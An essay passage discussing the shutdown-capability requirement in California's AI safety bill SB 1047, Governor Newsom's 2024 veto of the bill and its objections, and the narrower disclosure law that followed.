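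The early deadline makes sense for a shutdown mechanism. A developer can't know before training which dangerous abilities a model will acquire, but it can still build a way to cut off the computers. The ability to shut a model down is useful against many hazards, so the risk of guarding against the wrong one is small. Building this should also be cheap compared with a training run that costs $100 million. Deciding in advance when to use it is harder, which is presumably why the bill called for an annual review.

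A shutdown isn't always a safe state, though. If hospitals or power companies depend on a model, switching it off could hurt people. The bill required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. Requiring a fallback for such customers in advance would have been better, since developers have little time to arrange one during an emergency.

Another objection is that nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The bill addressed this by covering only copies that the developer controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise describes the duty as applying to models that companies "directly control". This limit was fair to developers of open-weight models, but it left out the copies that are hardest to stop.

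Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for trivial uses. He thought this approach could give the public a false sense of security, and wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

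These are reasonable objections to the bill as a whole, but they are weaker against the shutdown requirement, which the message never mentions. Before training a model, a developer can't judge how risky its uses will be, so a rule that applies at that stage needs some other test, and the developer at least knows the model's size. Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

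Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.
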